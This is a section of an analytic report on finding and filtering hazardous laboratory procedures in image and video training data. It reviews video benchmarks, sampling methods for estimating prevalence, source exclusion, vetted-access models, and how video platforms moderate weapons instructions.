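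Deng and colleagues found that some older models could extract more information from the videos than their initial scores suggested. Prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro to reason step by step raised its score on the same videos from 27.5% to 48.6%, and GPT-4o's from 24.9% to 35.0%. The team also examined the wrong answers of two older Gemini models, most of which had more than one cause. They found a misreading of the picture in 71%, faulty reasoning in 63% and missing expertise in 49%.

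*WeMM-Video* (2026) lists SciVideoBench scores for five systems, ranging from 32.7 to 64.2. None beats Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2025 result, but five systems are too few to conclude that progress has stopped.

*LabOPBench* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 756 questions about laboratory decisions. Seven of the eight models scored lowest on questions about the work that follows the main experiment, which often required them to interpret an observation in light of earlier operations and the state of the sample. Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness.

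### Picture, narration or prior knowledge

A model can do well on a video test without using the video. Deng and colleagues give an example from an earlier benchmark, in which the video shows someone blowing air into limewater and the model must calculate how much precipitate 2.24 litres of the gas would produce. The question includes the volume, so a model that can do the chemistry can answer without the video.

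Deng and colleagues' own test is more resistant to this, though not immune. GPT-4o scored 5.8 points above chance from the question text alone and 14.9 points above chance with the video, so nearly two-fifths of its margin could have come from the text alone. They ran the text-only test on GPT-4o and the Qwen2.5 models but not on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest score, so it is unknown how much of that score came from prior knowledge. Every video also has a published paper, which may have been in a model's pretraining data.

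Sound added only 2.7 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, and Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the picture matters most. But the silent videos still contained some of the narration as text, because a script had printed critical spoken details that were not visible, such as a mass or a temperature, on the frames. This weakens their argument, since removing the sound from ordinary footage could have a larger effect.

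Even so, developers can't assume that a video's frames are harmless once they have dealt with its transcript. InternVL-3-78B-Instruct scored 38.8% with only 32 stills from each video, an average of one every 15 seconds. Qwen2.5-72B, from the family of language models on which InternVL-3-78B-Instruct is built, scored 18.9% from the text. The stills, some of which showed printed details, were apparently enough to double the score.

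### Turning a recording into a protocol

Current systems come closest to passing on practical know-how when they write up a filmed procedure. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* describes an assistant that Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann (2025) built for their protein-research laboratory using Google's Gemini 2.5 models. A researcher films a procedure while explaining it aloud, and the assistant turns the video and speech into a formatted protocol within minutes.

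The team tried this on ten procedures, from simple pipetting to operating a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. Human raters compared the results with the laboratory's established protocols and gave them an average of 4.1 out of 5 for qualities such as completeness and technical accuracy. The rating doesn't separate what the assistant saw from what the researcher told it, or from the examples and background knowledge of the field that the team supplied. A protocol can also read well to an expert even if a newcomer would fail with it.

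Another part of the assistant compares a recording with a written protocol and flags departures from it. In the test, a scientist deliberately made 70 mistakes across 28 filmed experiments with 421 steps in total. The assistant caught 74% of the mistakes (about 52), but only 41% of its flags were correct, which implies about 75 false alarms. Its reported accuracy of 77% is lower than the roughly 83% that a system would score by never flagging anything.

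The assistant detected 91% of omitted steps, but only 53% of errors in performing a step and 38% of changes in step order. It processed one frame per second, so it could miss quick actions such as mouse clicks, which caused most of the false alarms. It also confused similar-looking specialised equipment and struggled to see exactly where on a piece of equipment the researcher was working. A beginner with a protocol at hand probably needs more help with badly performed steps, almost half of which the assistant missed, than with forgotten ones.

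These results come from one laboratory, and the team developed the assistant's prompts in the same setting. Skowronek and colleagues expect newer models to do better, as they saw an improvement when they switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Checking a recording took about two minutes and cost less than a dollar, so the price would discourage few people from using such a system.

### Generating a demonstration

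A model could also convey a procedure by generating a video of it. *LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video generators on 204 short laboratory tasks. Most of the source footage came from public video sites, with some from ExpVid and some from *FineBio* (2024), a collection of mock experiments in which people handle water instead of real reagents. Each generator received a written instruction and the opening frame of a real recording, and had to generate the rest of the video. About half the tasks involve one to three actions, and the others involve four to ten.

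A judge then checked each clip against a list of requirements. The list covers six aspects. Four count towards a graded score: whether objects stay the same, whether the right actions happen in the right order, whether things end up in the right state, and whether the physics is believable. The other two, continuity of the scene and safety, are pass-or-fail conditions. The score for each graded aspect *d* is

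*S*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + *V*(*d*))

where *V*(*d*) adds 1 for each critical requirement that the clip fails, 0.5 for a standard one and 0.25 for a minor one. The overall score is

(*S*₁ × *S*₂ × *S*₃ × *S*₄)^(1/4) × *C* × *G*

The completion factor *C* is 1 if the clip meets every critical requirement, 0.5 if it fails one and 0 if it fails more than one. *G* is 0 if the scene changes inexplicably or the clip shows something unsafe, and 1 otherwise.

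Suppose a clip of someone zeroing a laboratory balance is perfect except that the hand never presses the button. If the list has one critical requirement for that action, the clip scores 0.5 for actions and 1 for everything else. The fourth root of 0.5 is 0.84, and the completion factor halves that to 0.42. If the display also fails to reset, and that is critical too, the clip scores zero. An average of 46 out of 100 therefore doesn't mean the generator got 46% of the steps right.

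| Generator | Judged by GPT-5.6 Sol | Judged by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 46.3 | 51.3 | 44.3 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 43.0 |
| Wan 3.0 | 44.4 | 60.1 | 37.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 25.9 | 20.6 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 22.8 | 24.6 | 11.5 |
| LTX 2.3 | 22.1 | 29.9 | 3.0 |
| LingBot Video | 19.5 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.4 | 17.5 | 5.8 |

Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for their main results, in which MiniMax H3 scored highest, at 46.3. The same three generators ranked highest with every judge, but their order and scores varied. Human judges were stricter than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially with the weaker generators.

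The clips usually look more accurate than they are. On the longer tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gave MiniMax H3 95.6 for keeping objects consistent and 92.7 for believable physics, but only 61.2 for its actions and 45.6 for completing the task. The most common failures were leaving out a step, doing steps in the wrong order or acting on the wrong object. In other clips the action took place but its result, such as a change in the level of a liquid, did not appear. Someone who didn't already know the procedure would have trouble noticing these faults.

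LabInstruct tests whether a generator can depict a procedure, which it can do without having learned the procedure beforehand. The instruction for zeroing the balance, for example, specifies which button the finger presses and what the display should then read. A generator could therefore score well by following such instructions closely, while one that has learned the procedure could score poorly because it draws it badly.

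*SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video generators can predict the outcome of an experiment when the prompt doesn't state it. It contains 222 pairs of simple experiments that differ in one condition and should end differently. For instance, an unpeeled orange floats in water because of the air in its peel, while a peeled one sinks. A generator passes a pair only if both of its eight-second clips end correctly.

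The best of ten generators, Seedance 2.5, passed 24.8% of the pairs, and the worst passed 1.4%. A common failure was showing the same outcome in both clips, which happened in 56% to 92% of the pairs where both clips had a clear outcome, depending on the generator. When Yang and colleagues gave the six open-weight generators the correct outcome, the average pass rate rose from 5.6% to 19.5%, so failure to predict the outcome was only part of the problem.

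They also asked two of the models, which can answer in text as well as generate video, to predict the outcomes in words. Cosmos3-Super predicted both outcomes correctly for 63.1% of the pairs, but its videos showed both correctly for only 9.0%. Cosmos3-Nano scored 44.6% in text and 5.4% in video. These are brief physical effects, not laboratory procedures, but the gap suggests that bad video is poor evidence that a model lacks the underlying knowledge. A model could generate a faulty video of a procedure that it would describe correctly in writing.

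### Supplied video and learned know-how

In the recognition and reasoning tests, and in the protocol-writing assistant, the model receives the visual material as input. The results show that models can extract a good deal of information from a recording that a user supplies, particularly which objects and steps appear in it. They don't show that a model trained on similar recordings remembers how to do the work.

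O'Brien and colleagues' filtered text models could use a passage in the prompt without having its facts in their weights. Similarly, a model that had seen no laboratory footage in pretraining might do well on ExpVid by combining an ability to interpret everyday video with what it had read about experiments. Another model might have learned something useful from laboratory footage that doesn't show in its answers to questions about other people's recordings.

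Text-only runs on SciVideoBench come closer to measuring what a model has learned, but many of the questions are about a specific moment in one video, so general know-how is not enough to answer them. Cosmos3-Super's written predictions needed no picture, but the model could have learned those facts from text, and Yang and colleagues had no version trained without video for comparison. The IBM experiments show that training on laboratory footage helps, but only with labelling more footage. Isolating the effect of video would require two models trained on the same text, one of them also on the recordings, and questions that both have to answer in writing.

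Until somebody does that, a developer can't use high scores on these benchmarks to prove that a visual filter is necessary, or low scores to justify leaving it out. Someone who already has a recording of a hazardous procedure could also ask a model to write it up and check their attempts against it. Only controls on the model's use, such as screening uploaded video, could prevent that.

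## Finding laboratory procedures in image and video collections

Before choosing a filter, a developer needs to know how large its image and video training collections are, where they come from and roughly how many laboratory procedures they contain. Counting laboratory procedures of every kind first makes sense, because hazardous ones look much like harmless ones and are probably a small fraction of the total.

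### Images from the web

LAION-5B is one of the largest public collections of image-text pairs. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) assembled its 5.85 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They started with some 50 billion images that had alt text and discarded about 90% of them using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. A photograph of a laboratory bench probably stayed in the collection if its alt text described it accurately, but not if the alt text was just "Figure 3". The remaining pairs therefore tend to be the ones a model can learn most from.

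Schuhmann and colleagues break the collection down by language but not by subject. About 2.32 billion pairs have English text, 2.26 billion have text in other languages, and the rest have no clear language. Each pair also has scores for sexual content and watermarks, but no label a developer could use to find laboratory images.

*DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, an even larger pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that also comes from Common Crawl and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. Its curators distribute a list of web addresses, and users download the images themselves. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a sample in April 2025 for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, and 21.4% of the links failed. Two developers who both say they train on CommonPool may therefore have different images, so an inventory has to cover each developer's own copy.

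Rare material can go unnoticed in collections of this size. Schuhmann and colleagues had used CLIP to filter out illegal content, but in 2023 an outside researcher found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the collection that December and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. By then, the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen had trained on parts of the original.

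*2.5 Years in Class* (2025), by researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, compares several collections of interleaved documents. Documents average 2.5 images and 816 tokens in OBELICS, and 3.9 images and 574 tokens in a sample from OmniCorpus. The paper criticizes such collections for containing many logos, advertisements and news items and little basic knowledge. But it promotes a rival collection and doesn't count the procedures in any of them. Even if procedures are rare, the interleaved format would preserve a page of step-by-step photographs and instructions intact.

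Outsiders usually can't list the collections used to train closed models. Hong, Hutson and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model had been trained on CommonPool, because developers often do not disclose their training data.

### Figures from scientific papers

Scientific figures are better documented. For *BIOMEDICA*, Lozano, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 24 million figures with their captions from six million open-access biomedical articles. Software sorted the figures into 2,000 clusters by appearance. Specialists spent only 103 hours labelling the clusters by what most of the images in each had in common, and every figure received its cluster's label.

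| Type of figure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plots and charts | 12,389,066 | 51.5% |
| Illustrative diagrams | 2,919,995 | 12.1% |
| Microscopy | 2,517,332 | 10.5% |
| Clinical imaging | 1,928,158 | 8.0% |
| Chemical structures | 1,128,082 | 4.7% |
| Tools and materials | 272,399 | 1.1% |
| All other types | 2,914,968 | 12.1% |

The shares are calculated from the counts, and the paper's own text puts plots and charts somewhat higher, at 57%.

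None of these types corresponds to laboratory procedures. "Tools and materials" includes laboratory equipment, but also medical equipment and electronic circuits, and a picture of equipment may not show how to use it. The diagrams include flowcharts and drawings, some of which may set out a protocol, but also biochemical pathways and charts of how patients entered a study. If most procedural figures are among the tools, diagrams and chemical structures, a developer would have to examine 4.3 million figures, or 18% of the collection. Microscopy figures might matter too, because they include pictures of healthy and unhealthy cells.

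The clusters average about 12,000 figures, so a few photographs of apparatus in a cluster of something else get the wrong label and aren't counted as apparatus. The method therefore maps a collection's common content quickly but is poor at finding rare images.

Developers already use these figures for training. *Beyond Captions* (2026) describes how to prepare BIOMEDICA for continued pretraining, which is further training of an existing model on a large new collection. The method adds the passages in each article that discuss a figure. These have a median length of 338 tokens, compared with 64 for captions. Lozano and colleagues discarded the video files that came with some articles, so a developer who collected the articles again might include videos that BIOMEDICA's counts omit.

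### Class videos and filmed experiments

*2.5 Years in Class* describes a collection of instructional videos. The researchers had a language model list 3,915 teaching topics in six subjects, searched YouTube for each topic and kept the 75,000 videos (22,697 hours) that passed automatic checks. They then turned the videos into documents that interleave still frames, speech and on-screen text.

Chemistry accounts for 4,500 of the videos and 2,643 hours, and biology is not among the six subjects. The paper does not report how much of the chemistry takes place at a laboratory bench. The topics are at school level, and the researchers favoured slides, blackboards and animations. Their software also dropped a clip's frames if an automatic description of them had little in common with the speech. This filter would tend to remove demonstrations narrated with "like so", where tacit knowledge is most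 likely to be. Another developer could use the same videos without this filter.

The researchers also checked 100 randomly chosen videos by hand. None was about chemistry, although chemistry makes up 6% of the collection. A random sample of 100 videos would miss a subject that common only about once in 500 attempts, so there may have been a problem with the sampling or the subject labels.

JoVE, the journal of filmed methods that supplied the videos for ExpVid and SciVideoBench, consists almost entirely of laboratory procedures. It has published at least 12,000 video protocols. If they average eight minutes, like the videos in ExpVid, they total about 1,600 hours. The share of these videos that a hazard filter should remove is unknown.

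*FineBio* is tiny by comparison. It records 14.5 hours of laboratory work from six angles. In it, 32 people complete 226 mock runs of seven common molecular biology protocols, skipping the waiting times. Annotators marked 3,541 steps and 50,659 hand operations, which last 0.9 seconds on average. This makes FineBio useful as a source of harmless examples for training or testing software that recognises laboratory work. But it is tidier than most real footage, because the team filmed in only two locations with 33 standard pieces of equipment, and repeated any run with an unrecoverable mistake or steps in the wrong order.

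General collections and platforms contain laboratory footage too. According to the FineBio paper, Ego4D, a broad collection of first-person video, includes 25 hours of biological experiments. Fu and colleagues found much of the real footage for LabInstruct on YouTube and Bilibili. Leaving out JoVE therefore does not exclude all filmed experiments, though neither source gives the share of laboratory video on such platforms.

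### Estimating how common procedures are

Where a collection has no useful labels, a developer has to estimate from a sample. The obvious way is to pick images at random and have people check them. If a share *p* of the images show a procedure, the probability that *n* random images include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

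*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If people check 3,000 images and find none that show laboratory procedures, the share that do is probably below 0.1%. In a collection of five billion, that could still be up to five million images. To lower that limit to 5,000 images, they would have to check three million without finding one. At ten seconds per image, this would take more than 8,000 hours.

A type of image can be rare in a large dataset and still appear more than 100,000 times. In their audit of CommonPool, Hong, Hutson and colleagues estimate that the pool contains at least 136,000 images of people's résumés, or about one image in 94,000. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 images would have a 3% chance of containing one or more. The team downloaded 12.8 million random images, used software to flag likely résumés, checked those by hand and scaled the confirmed count up to the whole pool.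 This method can detect much rarer material than a small sample can, but it misses whatever the software doesn't flag, so the estimate is a lower bound.

Reading the text inside the images helped find candidates. The software flagged possible addresses in the text of 1.4 million images but in only 370,000 captions, although many of these detections were wrong.

Stratified sampling also covers the images that the software considers unlikely. The software first scores every image for how likely it is to show a procedure. The developer divides the collection into groups by score, and people check a random sample from each group, including the lowest. The estimated total is

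*T* = *N*₁ × (*h*₁/*n*₁) + *N*₂ × (*h*₂/*n*₂) + *N*₃ × (*h*₃/*n*₃)

where *N* is the number of images in a group, *n* the number checked and *h* the number of hits. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of five billion images show someone grafting a fruit tree:

| Score | Images | Checked | Hits | Estimated number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 million | 1,000 | 200 | 1 million | 1.1 million |
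| Middle | 495 million | 1,000 | 2 | 990,000 | 3.1 million |
| Low | 4.5 billion | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 million |

The estimate is about two million images, based on 202 hits. If it is right, a simple random sample of 3,000 would typically have found only one or two. But the low-scoring group could still contain up to 13.5 million more, and reducing that bound to 100,000 would take 135,000 checks without a hit. Stratified sampling makes it much easier to estimate the number of images the software can recognise, but helps little in estimating how many it misses.

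Known examples can give a better idea of what is in the low group. Suppose the developer collects 500 grafting photographs from sources that were not used to train the software, and five of them get low scores. If the 500 are typical, about 1% of all grafting images are in the low group, or roughly 20,000 images. This estimate assumes that the unknown images resemble the known ones, which is doubtful for hazardous procedures because the examples experts know about are likely to be easier to recognise.

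Online platforms face a similar problem when they measure how much prohibited content people see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for more than a year. It oversamples content that looks risky or has many views, then corrects for this in the estimate. In the standard form of this correction, a violating item that had a one in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 items. A multimodal language model labels the sample according to written policies, and the team validates the model's labels against a reference set. The system measures the share of views that go to prohibited content rather than the share of items that are prohibited. A developer could likewise count how often a model trains on each image, since the same image may appear many times. LAION-5B contained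 an estimated 700 million duplicates, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

A language model could also label the 135,000 images from the low group, but people would have to check every hit. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless image in 1,000, it would produce about 135 false hits. They would also have to test the model on known examples to estimate how many relevant images it missed.

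A developer who claims that hazardous images are rare in its data should be able to publish the size of each group, the number of images checked and the number of hits. The list of flagged images should stay private because publishing it would help people find them. CommonPool's curators published the position of every face their software detected so that users could blur the faces, but this also made the faces easy to extract.

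### Filtering items or excluding sources

Once the inventory is done, the developer can filter each collection item by item or exclude whole sources, such as a journal, a video channel or a subject category. Excluding whole sources doesn't require software that recognises hazards, and outsiders who can see the list of sources can easily check what was excluded. However, it removes much more harmless material than filtering item by item.

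Suppose 12 of JoVE's 12,000 films were hazardous. Excluding the journal would remove all 12, along with 11,988 harmless films. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would remove about 11 of the hazardous films and 120 harmless ones, leaving one hazardous film in the data. Which is better depends on how much harm that film could do and how useful the harmless films are. JoVE's 1,600 hours are probably a very small part of the video available to a large developer, so excluding them would hardly affect a model's general abilities. The loss would mainly affect legitimate laboratory uses, such as assistants like the one Skowronek and colleagues built to write protocols and spot mistakes.

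The choice is different for LAION-5B, because a developer who excluded the whole collection would lose billions of useful images. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would remove about 58 million harmless images, only 1% of the total. The damage to science could still be greater than this share suggests, since the filter's mistakes are likely to be concentrated in biology and chemistry, where harmless images look most like hazardous ones.

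Excluding a source does not remove copies of its material elsewhere. Hong, Hutson and colleagues traced one identity document in CommonPool to a social media account, but CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it from the data. Figures and video clips can spread in the same way.

Subject categories also have gaps. In *A Large-Scale Vision-Language Dataset Derived from Open Scientific Literature* (2025), Lozano, Sun and colleagues explain that users can filter BIOMEDICA by its metadata, including journal, keywords and standard medical subject headings. A developer could use these to exclude infectious disease research, for example. But the heading for COVID-19 alone appears 149,167 times, so this filter would remove a lot of research on treatment and public health. It would also miss articles without subject headings, and the count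 of headings in *BIOMEDICA* includes 375,532 entries of "None".

An experiment by the same team gives some idea of how excluding a category affects a model. They removed plots, tables and other figures that were not biomedical images, then trained a version of CLIP called BMC-CLIP on the rest. It outperformed earlier models on tests of classifying and retrieving biomedical images, even though the filtered set had only about six million of the 24 million figures. Those tests would not have shown a loss of skill at reading plots. Likewise, a developer who excludes laboratory figures would need to test laboratory skills to see what the model has lost.

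Adding a source later is easier than removing one after training. LAION took eight months to replace its collection, and the new version did not change models already trained on the old one. Developers therefore have good reason to hold back a source like JoVE until someone has reviewed it, even if they expect to use most of it.

### A separate model for vetted users

A developer could also train a second model on the held-back material and offer it only to people, such as vaccine researchers, whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The public model would lack some legitimate laboratory knowledge, but scientists who need that knowledge could still get it from the second model.

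The developer could make the second model by training an existing one further. Lozano and colleagues made BMC-CLIP this way, using four Nvidia H100 processors to train a model on biomedical figures after it had already been trained on CommonPool. BMC-CLIP is small and only matches images with text, so the same approach would take far more computing power with a large model that writes answers. The further training might also not restore everything that filtering removed, just as fine-tuning did not fully restore O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

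If further training works well for the developer, it could also work for an attacker who can change the public model's weights and obtain the same data. Data from open-access papers is easy to obtain. A separate model therefore makes more sense when the developer keeps both models' weights private. The second model would also need stronger protection against theft, because it would contain the knowledge the developer kept out of the first.

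Another option is to give vetted users the public model together with a searchable archive of the held-back material. Lozano and colleagues tested a similar arrangement for harmless medical knowledge. When four language models could search BIOMEDICA, their performance on 50 questions about medical guidelines improved by an average of 36%. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could also use text supplied in the prompt. With this arrangement, the developer could withdraw access to the archive at any time, and no model would have the hazardous material in its weights. However, the archive may help less with recognising faults in a photograph of someone's work.

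Both arrangements depend on vetting that is strict enough to keep the withheld material from the people the developer wants to exclude, but not so strict that it shuts out legitimate researchers who have no large institution to vouch for them.

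## What video platforms remove before the data is collected

YouTube and other large platforms remove some weapons instructions under their own rules and some because the law requires it, so a developer who collects videos from them gets a collection that is already filtered. Whether the worst recordings are gone depends on what the rules cover, how well the platform enforces them and when the developer copied the videos.

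### What the rules prohibit

YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* prohibits instructions for making explosives "meant to injure or kill others". Its *Firearms policy* prohibits instructions for making firearms, ammunition and certain accessories, whether or not anyone intends harm.

Meta's *Violence and incitement*, the equivalent standard for Facebook, is stricter than YouTube on explosives, because the context has to show a harmless purpose.

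| Instructions for | YouTube prohibits them if | Meta's standard prohibits them if |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | The explosive is meant to injure or kill | Nothing in the context shows a non-violent purpose, such as fireworks |
| Firearms | They explain how to make a firearm, ammunition or certain accessories | The rule for other weapons applies |
| Other weapons and attacks | They teach activities meant to kill or severely harm people | The words state a goal of serious injury or death, or the images show or simulate it, and the context is not non-violent |

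YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material. Its staff first decide whether a video breaks a rule and then whether it contains enough context to stay up. Suitable context can include explaining what is happening or discouraging viewers from copying it. "Don't try this at home" alone may not be enough, and for the riskiest content the context has to be in the picture or sound. Instructions for making a firearm, or a bomb meant to hurt people, may not qualify however much context the uploader adds.

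These exceptions make sense for human viewers, who may heed a warning, but less sense for training data, because a model trained on the frames receives the same sequence of steps with or without the warning.

The rules also allow videos of ordinary laboratory technique. A university's film on growing cells breaks none of them, even if the same technique would help a weapons programme, because the film shows no weapon and isn't meant to hurt anyone. Neither company's rules on weapons instructions name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, although a video that openly taught viewers to kill people with one would break them. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' text filter selected documents by their technical content, whatever the author's purpose. Platform moderation therefore overlaps with a CBRN filter mainly on videos that state a violent aim.

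### From automated flag to removal

YouTube's software scans a video as soon as someone tries to publish it. YouTube says it generally sends flagged videos to trained reviewers, but removes some without review if it is highly confident they break the rules. It also automatically removes re-uploads of videos that reviewers have already rejected. Users and approved organisations can flag videos too, and human reviewers decide those cases.

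Reviewers can also restrict a video instead of removing it. People who are not signed in cannot see age-restricted videos, so a program that collects videos without an account would probably miss them. The restriction then unintentionally keeps these videos out of training data, though perhaps not for Google, which owns YouTube and develops AI models.

In a document on the Singapore regulator's website, YouTube says that machine learning helps it find content similar to what it has already removed. Such software probably works best on common violations, because a platform that has rarely or never removed a particular kind of laboratory video has few or no examples to train the software on.

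One Facebook case shows that automated removal can be fast while the recorded reason is unreliable. In June 2023, a user posted a labelled diagram of a weapon component, with instructions in the caption. *Weapons Post Linked to Sudan's Conflict* (2024), from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, reports that a classifier removed the post after seven minutes, without human review and after only a few views. When the user appealed, a reviewer found that the post broke a different policy from the one the classifier had applied. Meta later returned to the classifier's reason, which the Board upheld, but had meanwhile told the user that the offence was hate speech. A developer that obtained records like these to train its own classifier would need to check the labels first.

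Platforms remove some material that their rules allow and miss some that they prohibit. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the precision of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. Those figures cover every kind of violation and don't measure how much prohibited material Meta missed. Fortune (2024) reported that YouTube recommended videos on making firearms fully automatic to researchers' test accounts. Many of the videos the accounts were shown broke YouTube's rules. The test doesn't give an overall miss rate, but it shows that prohibited material can stay up long enough for the platform to recommend it.

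### Matching copies of known files

A platform recognises a re-upload by comparing the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents, with the hashes of files it has already removed. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Perceptual hashes are similar for pictures that look alike.

PDQ, a method that Facebook made public in 2019, starts by reducing a picture to brightness values on a grid of 64 by 64 points. It then describes the grid as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and keeps 16 × 16 = 256 numbers for the coarser patterns. Each number above the median becomes a 1 and each of the others a 0. To compare two pictures with hashes *a* and *b*, the software counts the positions at which they differ:

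*d*(*a*, *b*) = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*₂₅₆ − *b*₂₅₆|

A common rule treats two pictures as a match if *d* is 31 or less. If the bits of unrelated pictures were independent and random, two such pictures would differ in 128 of their 256 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ¼) = 8. A distance of 31 is about 12 standard deviations below that average, so accidental matches would almost never happen. In real pictures the bits are not independent, so accidental matches are more common, perhaps especially among diagrams with similar layouts on a white background.

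If someone saves a photograph of a grafted apple branch at lower quality, the coarse patterns hardly change, so the copy should still match. A heavily cropped copy may not, and a new photograph of the same branch from the other side will have an unrelated hash. Small lettering largely disappears on the 64-by-64 grid, so two diagrams with the same drawing but different labels might match even if only one is worth removing. For video, software can hash a series of frames and compare the sequences.

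Companies can share hashes without sharing the files themselves. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation that four technology companies founded in 2017, runs a database of shared hashes. In its annual report for 2024, GIFCT (2025) counted 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts represented in it. The database covers terrorist and violent extremist material, so an ordinary laboratory film is outside its scope. A working group has examined the criteria for adding items, and GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* proposed changes to make the database more transparent and accurate.

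Anthropic joined the forum in 2025, along with TikTok and the software-sharing site GitHub, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Membership alone is no evidence that a company checks its training data against the database.

Once a reviewer has found a hazardous figure in one collection, developers could still use hash matching to find copies in others, even where the caption is harmless. OpenAI removed copies of opted-out images from its image-generation data in a similar way. But someone has to recognise the first copy, and has to do so again for each new recording of the same procedure.

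### Legal duties

The EU's regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, allows an authority in a member state to order a hosting service to remove an item within one hour. Its definition of terrorist content includes instructions for making or using explosives, firearms, other weapons or "noxious or hazardous substances" in order to commit a terrorist offence. The definition therefore covers some chemical and biological material that the platforms' rules do not name. The regulation exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research. A company that systematically fails to comply with orders can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

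The hour starts when the company receives the order, so the video may already have been online for years. Authorities also use the power sparingly. The European Commission had counted at least 349 orders by the end of 2023, while platforms remove millions of videos each quarter under their own rules.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's broader law on online platforms, relies on other laws to define what is illegal. It sets out how authorities can issue orders and how users can report content, and requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Meta (2025) reports 1,965 orders from EU authorities to act against illegal content on Facebook. Of these, 92 fell under violence and incitement, a category that includes threats as well as weapons instructions. Google's *EU DSA Report* cautions that its figures for such orders may not be comparable with those Google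 publishes voluntarily for other countries.

The Act also makes platforms explain removals to the affected user and send the explanations to a public database. These entries are of little use for building a hazard filter. TikTok's *Statement of reason details* (2026), an entry on a harassment case, gives only one fact behind the decision, that it followed a report of a violation, and otherwise restates the rule. The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Its first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for using a misleading verification badge and failing to provide access to advertising and research data, and did not concern the removal of weapons instructions.

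In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering the most serious kinds, and remove any illegal content quickly once they know about it. The most serious kinds include terrorism offences such as weapons training, which covers instruction in making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The regulator, Ofcom, has been able to enforce these duties since March 2025 and can fine platforms up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In an early case, in October 2025, it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information.

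These laws give platforms a reason to remove overt instructions, but they apply to services that make users' content available to others. A removal order to YouTube does not require an AI developer to delete a copy from a private training collection.

### What the removal figures count

YouTube removed 11.15 million videos for breaking its rules between April and June 2026, according to Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US*. Software was the first to detect about 11 million of them. Child safety accounted for 68.2% of the removals and "harmful or dangerous" content for 5.1%, or roughly 570,000 videos. YouTube's "harmful or dangerous" policy also covers dangerous pranks and hacking, and YouTube doesn't report a separate count for weapons instructions.

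YouTube removed another 86.68 million videos when it closed the channels that posted them, most often for spam. Many of these videos may have broken no rule themselves. The figures exclude videos that YouTube only restricted or that it removed for legal, privacy or copyright reasons.

Changes over time are hard to interpret. An earlier quarterly report, current in March 2025, shows that YouTube removed 1.51 million "harmful or dangerous" videos, well over twice the recent number. People may have since uploaded fewer such videos, or YouTube may have caught fewer or classified them differently. YouTube's log lists many changes to how it counts. In late 2025, for example, YouTube began publishing data on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, which may have moved some videos between categories.

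TikTok also reports how many videos people posted. Between April and June 2026, it removed about 188.3 million of more than 42.2 billion videos, or 0.45%, and reinstated 6.3 million after appeals, according to KDRTV's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos in Kenya* (2026). These figures still don't show how many prohibited videos TikTok missed.

If a platform removes *R* prohibited videos and its recall is *r*, the number it misses is

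*M* = *R* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

YouTube's published number of removals doesn't measure how many videos it missed. With 570,000 removals, it would have missed 30,000 videos at a recall of 95% and 570,000 at a recall of 50%.

YouTube publishes one estimate of what it misses, the Violative View Rate. Like the sampling system that Manickavasagam describes, it measures the share of views that go to prohibited content, so a recording with 40 views hardly affects it. But if a model were trained once on every video, that recording would appear in training as often as one with 40 million views. Reviewers also judge the sample by YouTube's own rules, so a laboratory film that those rules permit never counts as a miss, however hazardous its content.

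### Videos copied before removal

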